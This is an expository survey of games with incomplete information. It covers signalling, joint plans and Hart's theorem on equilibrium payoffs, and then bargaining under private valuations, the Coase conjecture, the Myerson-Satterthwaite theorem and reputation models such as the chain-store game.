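Games with one-sided information can be solved much faster if they have a convenient form. Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, consider games in which an evader heads for one of several possible targets while a pursuer tries to get close to the same target. Only the evader knows which target is real. The players' positions respond linearly to their controls, and the costs are quadratic.

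The evader can choose from infinitely many directions and speeds, but at each moment an optimal strategy needs at most as many different moves as there are targets. With two targets and ten time steps, the evader's play therefore forms a tree with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible endings. The solver in this May 2026 work separates what the evader reveals from how the evader moves. It first fixes the probability of each branch for each target, which determines the pursuer's beliefs throughout the tree. It then computes the best movements with standard formulas from control theory, adjusts the probabilities to improve the result, and repeats.

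Ghimire and colleagues checked the solver on a game with a known exact solution. In that solution, the evader moves the same way whichever target is real until about halfway through the game, then heads openly for the real one. The solver found this strategy in less than a minute, while their earlier method took five minutes.

In a second test, a drone had to land in one of two zones while an adversary, whose speed varied at random, tried to interfere. At each time step, the solver recalculated the drone's strategy from the current positions, which took 71.51 milliseconds on average over 1,600 runs. Recalculating lowered the drone's cost by about 0.11 on average compared with a strategy calculated in advance, but the reduction varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

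The solver covers only the informed player. The pursuer must solve a dual game, where the linear and quadratic structure helps less. Ghimire and colleagues leave a fast method for the pursuer to future work.

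## Partly common interests: signalling and agreement

When payoffs are not opposed, both players may gain if player 2 learns something about the state. Player 1 then wants to be believed, but player 2 must consider whether player 1 would have sent the same message in another state. Hart (1982), in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives the example of someone who buys a large number of shares in a small company. The buyer may know that the company has developed a profitable product, or may only want others to think so and bid up the price.

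This model changes the one-sided repeated game by giving each state two payoff matrices, one for each player. The solution is a uniform equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating in any long enough game. A zero-sum game with no uniform value, such as Game D or Game E, has no uniform equilibrium.

If both players know the state, then by the Folk Theorem the equilibrium payoffs are the long-run payoffs that some pattern of moves produces and that give each player at least what the other could hold them to. The players follow the pattern, and if one deviates, the other punishes them from then on. If the state is hidden, the equilibrium must also specify what player 1 reveals about it.

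### An example with five columns

Game G is adapted from an example of Hart's. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, but this choice affects neither player's payoff, so player 1 can use it only to send messages. Player 2 can pass, or lean or rush towards either state. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Pass | Lean a | Lean b | Rush a | Rush b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a | −1, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, −5 | −1, 6 | −1, −9 |
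| State b | −1, 0 | 0, −5 | 0, 4 | −1, −9 | −1, 6 |

Player 1 wants player 2 to lean, in either direction. If player 2 assigns probability p to state a, Lean a gives player 2 an expected payoff of 9p − 5 and Rush a gives 15p − 9. Player 2 therefore does best to pass when p is between 4/9 and 5/9, to lean towards a between 5/9 and ⅔, and to rush towards a above ⅔. The choices for state b mirror these.

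Suppose the states are equally likely. If player 1 reveals nothing, player 2 passes, and the payoffs are −1 and 0. If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 rushes, and the payoffs are −1 and 6.

Player 1 does better by revealing part of the information. Player 1 opens with Top with probability ⅔ in state a and ⅓ in state b. After Top, player 2 assigns probability ⅔ to state a, so Lean a gives player 2 ⅔ × 4 − ⅓ × 5 = 1. Rush a gives ⅔ × 6 − ⅓ × 9 = 1 as well, so player 2 has no reason to prefer it. If player 2 leans towards a after Top and towards b after Bottom, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 1, which is better for both than if player 1 had revealed nothing.

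### Joint plans

Aumann, Maschler and Stearns introduced joint plans in 1968. In a joint plan, player 1 first sends a message through the rows it chooses in the opening rounds. With two rows, ten rounds allow 1,024 different messages, and these rounds do not affect the long-run average payoff. The players then follow a fixed pattern of moves that depends on the message. The pattern can combine several pairs of moves in any proportions, for example by alternating between two columns.

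If a player leaves the pattern, the other punishes them for the rest of the game. Player 2 does not know the state, so they punish with the tally from the zero-sum game, which can limit player 1's payoff in every state at once. Player 1 punishes by playing a zero-sum game to minimise player 2's payoff. Let v(p) be the most player 2 can guarantee in one round if nobody uses private information. Because player 1 knows the state, they can hold player 2's payoff to vex v at player 2's current belief.

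A joint plan is an equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

- In each state, all the messages that player 1 might send there lead to the same payoff for player 1, and no other message leads to a higher one.
- After each message, the pattern gives player 2 at least vex v at the new belief.
- Player 2's punishment can hold player 1 to the plan's payoffs in all states at once. This is possible if, for every belief q, the average of those payoffs weighted by q is at least u(q), which here is defined by player 1's payoffs alone.

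The first condition is needed because player 2 cannot detect a false message. The message is one that player 1 could have sent under the plan, so player 2 updates the belief as the plan prescribes. If a player leaves the pattern, the other player sees it at once, and the last two conditions make leaving unprofitable.

In Game G, the partly revealing plan gives player 1 a payoff of 0 after either message, in both states. Player 2 gets 1, exactly what player 2 could guarantee at a belief of ⅔ or ⅓, so player 2 has no reason to deviate. Player 1 has no reason to deviate either, because player 2 can hold player 1 to −1 by rushing.

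The first condition can also rule out a plan that player 1 would like to use. Suppose that state a has a prior probability of 0.9. By the splitting lemma, player 1 could move the belief to ⅔ with probability 0.3 and to 1 with probability 0.7, for an average payoff of −0.7. But in state a, player 1 gets 0 from the message that leads to ⅔ and −1 from the message that leads to 1. Player 1 would therefore always send the first message, and player 2 would learn nothing from it. The belief would stay at 0.9 and player 2 would rush. The plan would work only if player 1 could commit to it, like the sender in Markovian persuasion.

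Hart shows that a joint plan needs at most one more message than there are states. It needs only as many messages as states if no other joint plan is better for one player without being worse for the other.

### Does an equilibrium always exist?

Sorin proved in 1983 that every game of this kind with two states has a joint plan that is an equilibrium. Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk extended the result to any finite number of states in 1995.

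For each belief, player 1 can get a range of payoffs from patterns of play acceptable to player 2. Player 1 must be indifferent between the messages, so the same payoffs must be available at every belief to which a message might lead. It is difficult to find a set of beliefs that surrounds the prior and meets this condition.

The Borsuk-Ulam theorem in topology solves a similar problem. Any continuous function from a sphere to the plane takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. The 1995 proof uses a result of this type, with beliefs on different sides of the prior in place of opposite points.

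### A lottery that neither player can bias

At even odds, full revelation is also an equilibrium of Game G. Player 2 rushes towards whichever state player 1 announces, so player 1 gets −1 after either message and gains nothing by lying. Player 1 prefers the partly revealing plan, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0 instead of −1, while player 2 prefers full revelation, which gives player 2 a payoff of 6 instead of 1.

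The players could compromise by choosing between the two plans at random, but neither can trust the other to make the random choice. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns solved this with a jointly controlled lottery. Each player secretly tosses a coin to choose between two moves, and the combination of moves determines the plan.

| | Player 2 plays Pass | Player 2 plays Lean a |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays Top | partial revelation | full revelation |
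| Player 1 plays Bottom | full revelation | partial revelation |

If player 2 chooses by tossing a fair coin, each plan has probability ½ whether player 1 plays Top or Bottom. The same holds with the roles reversed, so neither player can change the odds alone. A player who makes any other move is punished as Hart prescribes for any visible deviation. Hart compares the lottery to the children's game in which two players each show one or two fingers and the outcome depends on whether they match. The lottery is safer than a single coin, which might be biased in a way that only one player knows.

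The players can get other probabilities by repeating the lottery. Suppose they repeat it until their moves fall on the diagonal, and choose partial revelation if this happens on an odd-numbered attempt. The probability of partial revelation is then ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = ⅔.

With equal odds, the lottery in Game G gives expected payoffs of −½ to player 1 and 3½ to player 2. No single joint plan can achieve this. Player 1's payoff does not depend on the state, so each message would have to give player 1 −½. Player 2 would therefore have to lean in some rounds and pass or rush in others. Player 2 is willing to do both only at beliefs of ⅓, 4/9, 5/9 and ⅔, where its payoff is at most 1.

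### Hart's theorem

Hart's theorem (1985) describes every equilibrium payoff of these games as the result of messages and jointly controlled lotteries. The description uses player 1's expected payoff in each state, player 2's expected payoff and player 2's belief. In Game G, player 1's payoff is the same in both states, so one number represents it.

| Point in the game | Player 1's expected payoff | Player 2's expected payoff | Belief in state a |
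|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −½ | 3½ | ½ |
| Lottery picks partial revelation | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Player 1 then plays Top | 0 | 1 | ⅔ |
| Lottery picks full revelation | −1 | 6 | ½ |
| Player 1 then announces state a | −1 | 6 | 1 |

The lottery changes player 1's expected payoff but not the belief. Messages can change the belief, but all the messages player 1 might send must give the same expected payoff, because otherwise player 1 would choose the one with the higher payoff. The belief and player 1's expected payoff are both martingales, and a process like this, in which at least one of them stays fixed at each step, is called a bimartingale. Hart proves that a pair of payoffs is an equilibrium payoff exactly when a bimartingale starts there and converges to agreements in which player 1 reveals nothing more.

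We can see why every equilibrium produces such a process by dividing each round into two halves, player 1's move and then player 2's. As in the zero-sum game, player 2's move cannot change the belief. Player 1's move cannot change player 1's expected payoff in the true state, because if one of the rows that player 1 might play led to a higher payoff than another, player 1 would always choose it, and player 2 could not detect the change.

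For the converse, Hart builds an equilibrium from any such process. The players communicate only in rounds n! (1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on). Between these rounds, they follow a pattern that matches the current point of the process. Each stretch is much longer than everything before it, so the average payoff comes close to the payoff from the latest pattern.

The theorem describes the equilibria but does not show that there are any. As Renault notes, nobody has derived an existence proof from it.

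### When no fixed number of steps is enough

In Game G, the players need one lottery and one message, but other games need more steps. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns gave examples in which each extra step, up to a third, makes new payoffs possible. A lottery may be worthwhile only because of the messages that follow it, and a message may be credible only because of a later lottery.

In 1986, Aumann and Hart gave an example, known as the "four frogs", in which no fixed number of steps is enough. The process moves within a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. The horizontal coordinate is player 1's payoff and the vertical coordinate is the belief, so each step must be either horizontal or vertical. The process may stop only at four points: (⅓, 0), (0, ⅔), (⅔, 1) and (1, ⅓). It starts at (⅓, ⅓) and moves as follows.

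| Current point | With probability ½, stop at | With probability ½, continue to |
|---|---|---|
| (⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, 0) | (⅓, ⅔) |
| (⅓, ⅔) | (0, ⅔) | (⅔, ⅔) |
| (⅔, ⅔) | (⅔, 1) | (⅔, ⅓) |
| (⅔, ⅓) | (1, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓) |

In every row, the current point is the average of the two points that may follow, and one coordinate does not change. The process stops with probability 1, but after n steps it is still going with probability 1/2ⁿ.

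No process with a limited number of steps can start at (⅓, ⅓) and always end at one of the four points. Just before its last step, such a process would be at an average of end points that share a coordinate. No two of the four points share one, so the process would already be at an end point. The same argument applies to each earlier step, so the process would have to start at one of the four points.

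In *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, Pęski observes that some equilibrium payoffs of games without discounting cannot be approximated with a limited number of revealing steps. The reason is that a small chance of further communication can be essential to the payoffs at the start, which is surprising because beliefs converge and so nearly all the information should come out early. Pęski shows that such an approximation is possible when players are patient but discount the future, there are two states, and player 2's payoffs do not depend on the state.

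### Talking before a single decision

The same methods apply to one-shot games if the players can talk first. Game theorists call such talk cheap if it is non-binding, unmediated and does not affect payoffs. Forges's *56 years of cheap talk* traces the study of such talk to the arms-control reports of Aumann, Maschler and Stearns.

*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) characterises the equilibrium payoffs of all two-player games in which one side is better informed and the players can talk for as long as they like before playing. It shows that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even though only one side has private information.

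Suppose that in game G the players talk and player 2 then chooses a column once. A single message from player 1 can lead to payoffs of 0 and 1 or of −1 and 6, but not to −½ and 3½. To reach those, the players must first run a lottery by speaking simultaneously, so player 2 has to take part in the conversation despite having no private information.

The game here ends after one decision, so punishment is impossible. Player 2 must therefore want to choose the agreed column at the current belief. But in the repeated game, the players may agree on a pattern that neither would choose in a single round. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, shows that the tools of repeated games also apply to persuasion, in which the informed side cannot lie.

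### When each player knows their own payoffs

Player 2 wants to know the state in Game G because player 2's payoffs depend on it. In games where player 2's payoffs do not depend on the state, player 1's information is useful to player 2 only for predicting what player 1 will do. Shalev proved in 1994 that every equilibrium payoff of such a one-sided game can also be achieved in an equilibrium where player 1 reveals the state completely.

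Suppose a joint plan tells player 1, in state a, to send message 1 with probability ¾ and message 2 with probability ¼. In the new plan, player 1 announces state a, and the players follow the pattern of play for message 1 in three quarters of the rounds and the pattern for message 2 in the rest. The other states work the same way, with their own probabilities.

Player 1 gets the same payoff as before in each state. Announcing a false state leads to a mixture of the old patterns, none of which gave player 1 more in the true state than player 1 already gets. Player 2 accepted each pattern in the old plan and gets the same payoff from it in every state, so player 2 also accepts any mixture of them. The argument fails in Game G, where player 2 accepts Lean a at a belief of ⅔ but demands a payoff of 6 when state a is certain.

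Koren showed in an unpublished 1992 manuscript that, with double-sided information, there may be no equilibrium even if both players know their own payoffs. Salomon and Forges (2015) found that this happens in a class of games about paying for a public good.

In a simple case, either player can pay ½ in each round to provide a shared good. A player who values the good gets 1 in every round in which at least one player pays, and a player who doesn't value it gets nothing from it. Each player independently values the good with some probability between 0 and 1, and privately knows whether they do.

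Suppose there is an equilibrium in which both players reveal all their private information. A player who doesn't value the good never pays, so a player who values it must pay in every round if the other doesn't value it. This earns the paying player ½, which they can always guarantee by paying. If both value the good, they can earn at most 1½ between them, because at least one of them has to pay.

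Suppose that a player who values the good pretends not to. If the other player values it, the other pays in every round and the pretender gets 1. If the other does not value it, the pretender can start paying and still get ½, as an honest player would. Honesty is therefore worthwhile only if it also earns 1 when both value the good. Both players would then have to earn 1, but a total of 2 is not feasible, so no such equilibrium exists.

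Salomon and Forges prove that if each player has a punishment that works against every type of opponent, all equilibrium payoffs are payoffs of fully revealing equilibria, so other kinds of equilibrium add no payoffs. In this game, refusing to pay is such a punishment, because it holds the opponent to ½ if they value the good and to 0 if they don't.

If everyone knows that player 2 values the good, the information is one-sided and an equilibrium exists. Player 2 pays in every round, whatever player 1 announces, so player 1 has no reason to lie. Player 2 earns ½ and could not guarantee more by refusing.

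The double-sided game has no equilibrium because waiting does not lower a player's payoff when only the long-run average counts, so each player prefers to wait until the other gives in. If players discount the future, waiting does lower their payoffs. Salomon and Forges show that the games in their class then have equilibria, which persist as the players become more patient.

### Open questions about existence

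The existence proofs for one-sided games assume that the players see each other's moves. In *A parameterized version of the Borsuk-Ulam theorem* (2007), Schick, Spież and colleagues consider games in which each player instead receives a signal that may depend on the state and both moves. They conjecture that an equilibrium always exists and call this the principal conjecture in the field.

Renault proved the conjecture in 2000 for signals that do not depend on the state. Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk proved it in 2002 for games in which player 1 can send signals to player 2 without revealing the state. Schick and colleagues reduced the general case to two statements in topology. They expected to be able to prove one of them, but the other was still open. The general conjecture remained open as of Renault's 2018 survey.

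In 2016, Neyman also asked whether an equilibrium exists when the first round counts for ⅓ of the total payoff and the long-run average of all later rounds counts for the rest. Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk (2018) prove in *Games of Incomplete Information and Myopic Equilibria* that an equilibrium exists when any finite number of opening rounds have their own weights.

Their proof depends on how player 2 interprets the opening moves. If player 1 departs from the prescribed strategy but plays only rows that it allows, player 2 does not notice and updates the belief as before. In each state, any row that gives player 1 a higher payoff at first must therefore lead to an agreement with a correspondingly lower payoff later. When payoffs combine a discounted sum over rounds with the long-run average, Simon and colleagues show only that approximate equilibria exist. It is still unknown whether an exact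 equilibrium always exists.

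## Reputation and bargaining with one or two unknown types

In most of the games so far, only the long-run average payoff counts, so a player can wait thousands of rounds without losing anything. In bargaining, a deal next year is worth less than the same deal today. The private information is usually the players' valuations (the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept) or how stubborn each player is. If only one player's type is unknown, the game often ends quickly on terms that suit that player. If both types are unknown, long delays are common, and sometimes no bargaining procedure can avoid waste.

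### A seller who does not know the buyer's valuation

A seller has a good that costs nothing to supply. The buyer's valuation v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only the buyer knows it. In each round the seller names a price, which the buyer accepts or refuses. Both players discount payoffs by a factor of δ per round, so a sale at price p in round t gives the seller δ^(t−1) × p and the buyer δ^(t−1) × (v − p).

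If the seller could commit to a single price forever, the best price would be ½. Half of the possible buyers would accept it, so the expected profit would be ¼. Without commitment, the seller has reason to charge less after the buyer refuses ½, and a buyer who expects this may refuse ½ even if the good is worth slightly more than that to them.

Buyers with higher valuations lose more by waiting, so if a buyer accepts a price, every buyer with a higher valuation accepts it too. After any refusal, the seller knows only that the valuation lies between 0 and some cutoff c, and the rest of the game is a smaller copy of the original. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 12*, credits Sobel and Takahashi (1983) with an equilibrium that uses this similarity. The price is always a fixed fraction γ of c, and each refusal lowers the cutoff to a fixed fraction x of c.

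The buyer at the new cutoff must be indifferent between the current price and the next one:

xc − γc = δ(xc − γxc).

For the seller, let U(c) be the expected profit from buyers with valuations up to c, and let λ = x/γ, so that a price p sells to everyone above λp. Then

U(c) = max over p of [ p(c − λp) + δU(λp) ].

If c rises slightly, the extra buyers all pay p, so the slope of U at c is p = γc. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives c − 2λp + δλγλp = 0. Since λγ = x and λp = xc, this becomes 1 − 2x + δx² = 0. The solution below 1 is x = (1 − √(1 − δ))/δ, and the buyer's condition then gives γ = x√(1 − δ). The first price is therefore

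γ = √(1 − δ)(1 − √(1 − δ))/δ.

| δ | First price | Seller's expected profit | Share of the possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 95% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

Only a small fraction of the remaining buyers accept each price, but the rounds pass quickly. With one offer a day and a discount rate of 10% a year, the first price is about 0.016, and more than half of the possible buyers have bought within 43 days.

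### The Coase conjecture

Ronald Coase predicted this result in 1972, using the example of a government that owns all the land for sale. A monopolist selling a durable good competes with the lower prices it will want to charge later. If it can change its price very frequently, the price should fall almost immediately to the competitive level. The same reasoning applies to one buyer with an unknown valuation and to a market of many buyers with different valuations.

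Wolitzky explains why the seller cannot hold out for a high price. If the seller skips one price and moves straight to the next, all later profit arrives one round sooner, which is worth about the remaining profit times one round's interest. The seller loses a little on the few buyers who would have paid the skipped price, because they now pay slightly less. Neighbouring prices can differ by no more than about a round's interest, or those buyers would have waited. When rounds are very short, there must be an early round in which hardly anyone buys, so the seller loses very little by skipping that round's price. Unless the remaining profit is also tiny, the seller gains by skipping.

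The Coase conjecture holds most firmly when everyone knows that the buyer values the good at more than it costs the seller. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, give an example in which half of the buyers value the good at 3, half value it at 1, and the cost is 0. If the discount factor δ is ½, the seller first charges 2, which the first group accepts, and then charges 1. A buyer who values the good at 3 gains 1 by paying 2 now, or ½ × 2 = 1 by waiting to pay 1. For any δ, the first price is 3 − 2δ and the second is 1, so at δ = 0.99 the first price is only 1.02.

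Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole proved in 1985 that games with such a gap between the cost and the lowest valuation have essentially one equilibrium. The seller eventually finds it best to sell to everyone at the lowest valuation, and this last step determines all the earlier ones. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere add in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2000) that, under a mild condition on the valuations, the number of rounds has an upper limit that does not depend on δ. Total delay therefore vanishes as rounds get shorter.

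When valuations reach down to the cost, as in the uniform example, no price is certain to end the game, so there is no last step to reason back from. The conjecture then holds only if buyers' strategies are stationary, meaning their response to a new lowest price does not depend on earlier prices. Gul and colleagues find infinitely many stationary equilibria of the uniform game when δ is large. The one derived above is the only one in which the buyers' strategy is smooth in a certain sense, but the first price tends to 0 in all of them.

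Without stationarity, the seller can do much better. Suppose buyers expect the seller to lower the price very slowly, and respond to any faster cut by expecting the Coase outcome from then on. The seller then has a reason to keep prices high. Ausubel and Deneckere showed in 1989 that, for δ close enough to 1, such equilibria can give the seller almost any profit between 0 and the full-commitment profit, which is ¼ in the uniform game.

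The prediction also depends on what is for sale and what else the buyer can do:

- If buyers can leave for a small sure benefit elsewhere, those who do not buy at once leave at once. Anyone who stayed would include a buyer with the lowest remaining valuation, and the seller would never charge less than that valuation. That buyer would therefore have done better to leave. The seller can thus charge the full monopoly price.
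- A data seller who can provide any part of a dataset at no extra cost has several equally efficient offers to choose from. *Coasian Dynamics with Set-Valued Allocative Efficiency* (2025) shows that this can restore the seller's power. When only one dataset and price can be on offer at a time, the low-price outcome is one of many equilibria.
- If the informed player's secret also matters to the other player, even one-sided information can stop trade. Suppose a used car is worth s to its owner and 1.5s to a buyer, where s is uniform on [0, 1] and only the owner knows it. A price p attracts owners with s up to p, whose cars are worth 0.75p on average to the buyer. Ausubel and colleagues show that no voluntary scheme that pays for itself can produce any trade here.

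### When neither knows the other's valuation

In the uniform game, an outsider could realize all gains from trade by fixing the price at 0, because the seller loses nothing and every buyer wants the good. If the seller's valuation is also private, there may be no price that every type of buyer and seller would accept.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a buyer and a seller whose valuations are independent, each with positive density over an interval, where the interiors of the two intervals overlap. They proved that no procedure that both players join voluntarily, and that needs no outside money, always leads to trade when the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

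By the revelation principle, a mediator can reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining game by asking both players for their valuations and then carrying out what they would have done. We therefore need to consider only procedures in which both players report their valuations to a mediator and have no reason to lie.

Suppose both valuations are uniform on [0, 1]. A mediator can get honest reports and efficient trade by charging the buyer the seller's reported valuation s and paying the seller the buyer's reported valuation b whenever b is greater than s. Each player's report affects whether they trade but not the price, so honesty is best. Each player gains b − s, but trade creates only b − s in total, so the mediator has to pay the difference, which averages 1/6.

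The mediator cannot recover the shortfall of 1/6 by charging for participation, because a seller with valuation 1 or a buyer with valuation 0 never gains from trade and would refuse to pay any fee. Any other efficient and honest scheme gives each type of player the same expected payoff as this one, apart from a fixed fee, so it cannot remove the shortfall either.

The best voluntary scheme without a subsidy produces trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. Its expected gains from trade are 9/64, or 84% of the possible 1/6. A simple game achieves the same gains. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with valuation s asks for ⅔s + ¼, and a buyer with valuation b offers ⅔b + 1/12.

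With probability 7/32, the players can infer from these prices that the buyer values the good more than the seller does, but by less than ¼. They are then supposed to walk away from a deal both know is worthwhile. Real bargainers would probably keep talking, but this cannot restore efficiency. Ausubel and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to bargaining over time if both players discount at the same rate. A deal at time t is then equivalent to a deal today that happens with probability e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate. Players may trade late instead of not trading at all, but the total gains still can't exceed the same 84%.

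Whether efficient trade is possible depends on the assumptions. If the seller's valuation is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 makes trade efficient, because each player just says whether they want to trade at that price. Correlated valuations can also make efficient trade possible. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that it is also possible if the players are sufficiently risk-averse.

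If two partners share an asset and their valuations are uniformly distributed, some scheme can always give it to the one who values it more, as long as neither owns more than about 79% of it. A partner who might end up either buying or selling has less reason to overstate or understate its value. In a market with m buyers and m sellers, the efficiency loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m².

### Delay as a signal

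Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, shows how rational bargainers can use delay to reveal their valuations. A seller with a high valuation expects to gain less from trade, so they lose less from each day of delay than a seller with a low valuation. A seller can therefore show that their valuation is high by waiting, but not by merely saying so.

In Cramton's model, both valuations lie between 0 and 1, and the players alternate offers but can wait as long as they like before making one. After making an offer, a player must wait for the other's reply. Both players wait at first, and the one with more to gain makes the first offer.

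Suppose valuations are uniformly distributed, the seller's is 0.1 and the buyer's is 0.4, and the minimum time between offers is negligible. Play then goes as follows.

1. The seller waits until discounting has reduced the value of any deal to about 74% of what it was, and then asks for 0.4. The length of the wait reveals that the seller's valuation is 0.1.
2. A buyer with a valuation of at least 0.7 would accept at once. This buyer waits until the value of a deal has halved again, which reveals a valuation of 0.4.
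3. The buyer offers 0.25, halfway between the two valuations, and the seller accepts.

The buyer wants to appear to value the good less, because that would lower the price. Let G be the buyer's true gain over the seller's valuation, here 0.3, and let g be the gain the buyer pretends to have. The price then leaves the buyer G − g/2, but the wait needed to make the pretence credible reduces the deal's value to a fraction g/0.6. The buyer's payoff is therefore g(G − g/2)/0.6, which is largest when g = G. A smaller g makes the wait too long, and a larger g makes the price too high.

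All worthwhile deals happen after at most two offers, but by then they have lost much of their value. In the example, the deal is worth only 37% of its initial value. The expected gains over all valuations are 3/32.

| Both valuations uniform on [0, 1] | Expected gains | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal happens at once | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary scheme without a subsidy | 9/64 | 84% |
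| Cramton's equilibrium | 3/32 | 56% |

The players who still do better under Cramton's equilibrium than under the best scheme are sellers with valuations above 0.57 and buyers with valuations below 0.43, who would rarely get to trade under the scheme.

This is only one of infinitely many equilibria, and it depends on the rule that players cannot revise an offer before the other replies. Suppose they could, and the seller has just revealed a valuation of 0.1. Only the buyer's type is still unknown, so the Coase conjecture applies, at least with stationary strategies. The price falls quickly to 0.1, and the seller earns nothing. Expecting this, the seller would never reveal the valuation. Cramton notes that in some earlier models, where only one player makes offers and the two ranges of valuations coincide, delay destroys all the gains from trade as offers become more frequent.

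### A reputation for fighting

A player's type can also be a fixed way of behaving. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, used this idea to explain why a firm might fight competitors at a loss.

A chain store has a branch in each of 100 towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and the competitors decide in turn whether to enter, having seen what happened in earlier towns. If a competitor stays out, the store earns 2 and the competitor 0. If the competitor enters and the store accepts the entry, the store earns 0 and the competitor ½. If the store instead starts a price war, the store loses 1 and the competitor loses ½.

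If everyone knows these payoffs, the store will not fight in the last town, so the last competitor enters. Fighting in the 99th town then cannot deter anyone, so that competitor enters too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because it seems obvious that a real store would fight early to scare off later competitors.

Now suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the store is a committed type, which always fights. Let p be the probability that competitors currently assign to the store being committed, and let n be the number of towns left, including the current one. A competitor enters only if the probability of a fight is below ½. In the last town, an ordinary store never fights, so the last competitor enters if p is below ½.

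In earlier towns, an ordinary store facing entry fights just often enough that a fight raises the belief to (½)^(n−1), where the next competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out. By Bayes' rule, the overall probability of a fight is then p/(½)^(n−1). The current competitor stays out if this probability is above ½, that is, if p is above (½)^n. If p is already above (½)^(n−1), the store always fights, and the competitor stays out.

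With p = 0.001, competitors stay out as long as ten or more towns are left, because (½)^10 is about 0.00098. The first 91 competitors therefore never enter. After that, an ordinary store that faces entry is willing to randomize between fighting and giving in, because fighting costs 1 but keeps the next competitor out half the time, which is worth ½ × 2 = 1.

### How much a reputation is worth

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalised earlier reputation results in 1989 to a patient player who meets a long series of opponents, each of whom plays once. If the opponents initially give the most favourable committed type some positive probability, then in every Nash equilibrium the patient player's payoff is nearly as high as if everyone knew that player to be that type.

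Suppose an ordinary store faces an endless series of towns and always fights. A competitor enters only if it thinks the probability of a fight is at most ½, so each fight at least doubles the belief that the store is committed to fighting. If that belief starts at 0.001, it passes ½ after at most nine fights, and nobody enters after that.

In general, let μ be the prior probability of the committed type, and suppose that an opponent responds unfavourably only if they give the committed action a probability of at most h. The number of unfavourable responses can't exceed ln μ / ln h. In the worst case they all come first, so the store loses 1 in each of the first nine towns and earns 2 afterwards. Its discounted average payoff per town is then about 1.74 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 1.97 with a factor of 0.999. A smaller prior adds only a few more fights, because the bound depends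 on its logarithm.

The bound requires opponents who care only about the current round. An opponent who also cares about later rounds may hold out today, even if sure what the other player will do, because of how it might affect later play. Wolitzky notes that the Coase conjecture allows a patient opponent, but in games without a gap it requires stationary strategies.

### Why reputations fade

In 2004, Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed that such reputations cannot last forever if opponents see the player's actions only through noisy signals. Under general conditions on the signals, the opponents in every equilibrium eventually become almost certain that an ordinary player is ordinary.

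As in the repeated games with a fixed state, beliefs must settle down. They can settle where the committed type is still plausible only if the signals no longer distinguish the two types. The ordinary player must then be behaving almost exactly like the committed type, with the opponents responding accordingly. But when signals are noisy, a single lapse barely changes a settled belief, so the ordinary player would gain by cheating and would not keep behaving like the committed type.

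For example, suppose customers get a good result 90% of the time when a firm makes an effort and 60% of the time when it does not. A committed firm always makes an effort, and an ordinary one does so in 90% of rounds. The committed firm therefore produces good results 90% of the time, and the ordinary firm 87%. This difference is hard to notice over ten rounds. But if the firm is ordinary, the odds customers assign to its being committed typically halve about every 150 rounds.

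This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which concerns the payoff from the start of the game, because a patient firm can earn most of that payoff while its reputation lasts. If customers could see the effort itself, an ordinary firm could imitate the committed type forever, and its reputation would never fade.

### When both players may be stubborn

Suppose two players bargain over how to divide 1, and each may be stubborn, always demanding a fixed share and accepting nothing less. An ordinary player can imitate a stubborn one. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) builds on Roger Myerson's result that if only one player may be stubborn and offers are frequent, the other player gives in almost at once, however unlikely stubbornness is.

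Wolitzky sketches the reason. If the possibly stubborn player never moves, the other must give in by some latest time. Shortly before that time, the other player gains almost nothing by holding out unless there is a substantial chance of a concession in the little time left. The same is true at each moment closer to the end, and the required chance is just as large each time. These chances must add up to at most 1, so they cannot all be substantial, and the wait cannot be long.

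This result simplifies the case in which both players may be stubborn. A player who changes their offer reveals that they are ordinary, while their opponent may still be stubborn. Changing an offer therefore leaves them about as badly off as accepting the opponent's demand. The game reduces to a war of attrition, in which each player decides only how long to wait before giving in.

Suppose that both players have a discount rate of 1 and each demands 0.6 of a surplus of 1. Player 1 is stubborn with probability 0.1 and player 2 with probability 0.01. If player 1 concedes, player 1 gets 0.4. By waiting for a short time dt instead, player 1 loses 0.4 × dt to discounting but gains 0.2 if player 2 concedes during that time. If player 2 concedes at rate λ, this happens with probability λ × dt. Player 1 is therefore indifferent between conceding and waiting when 0.2λ = 0.4, so λ = 2. By symmetry,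 player 1 also concedes at rate 2.

With discount rates r₁ and r₂ and demands α₁ and α₂, player 2 concedes at rate r₁(1 − α₂)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1), and player 1 concedes at rate r₂(1 − α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1).

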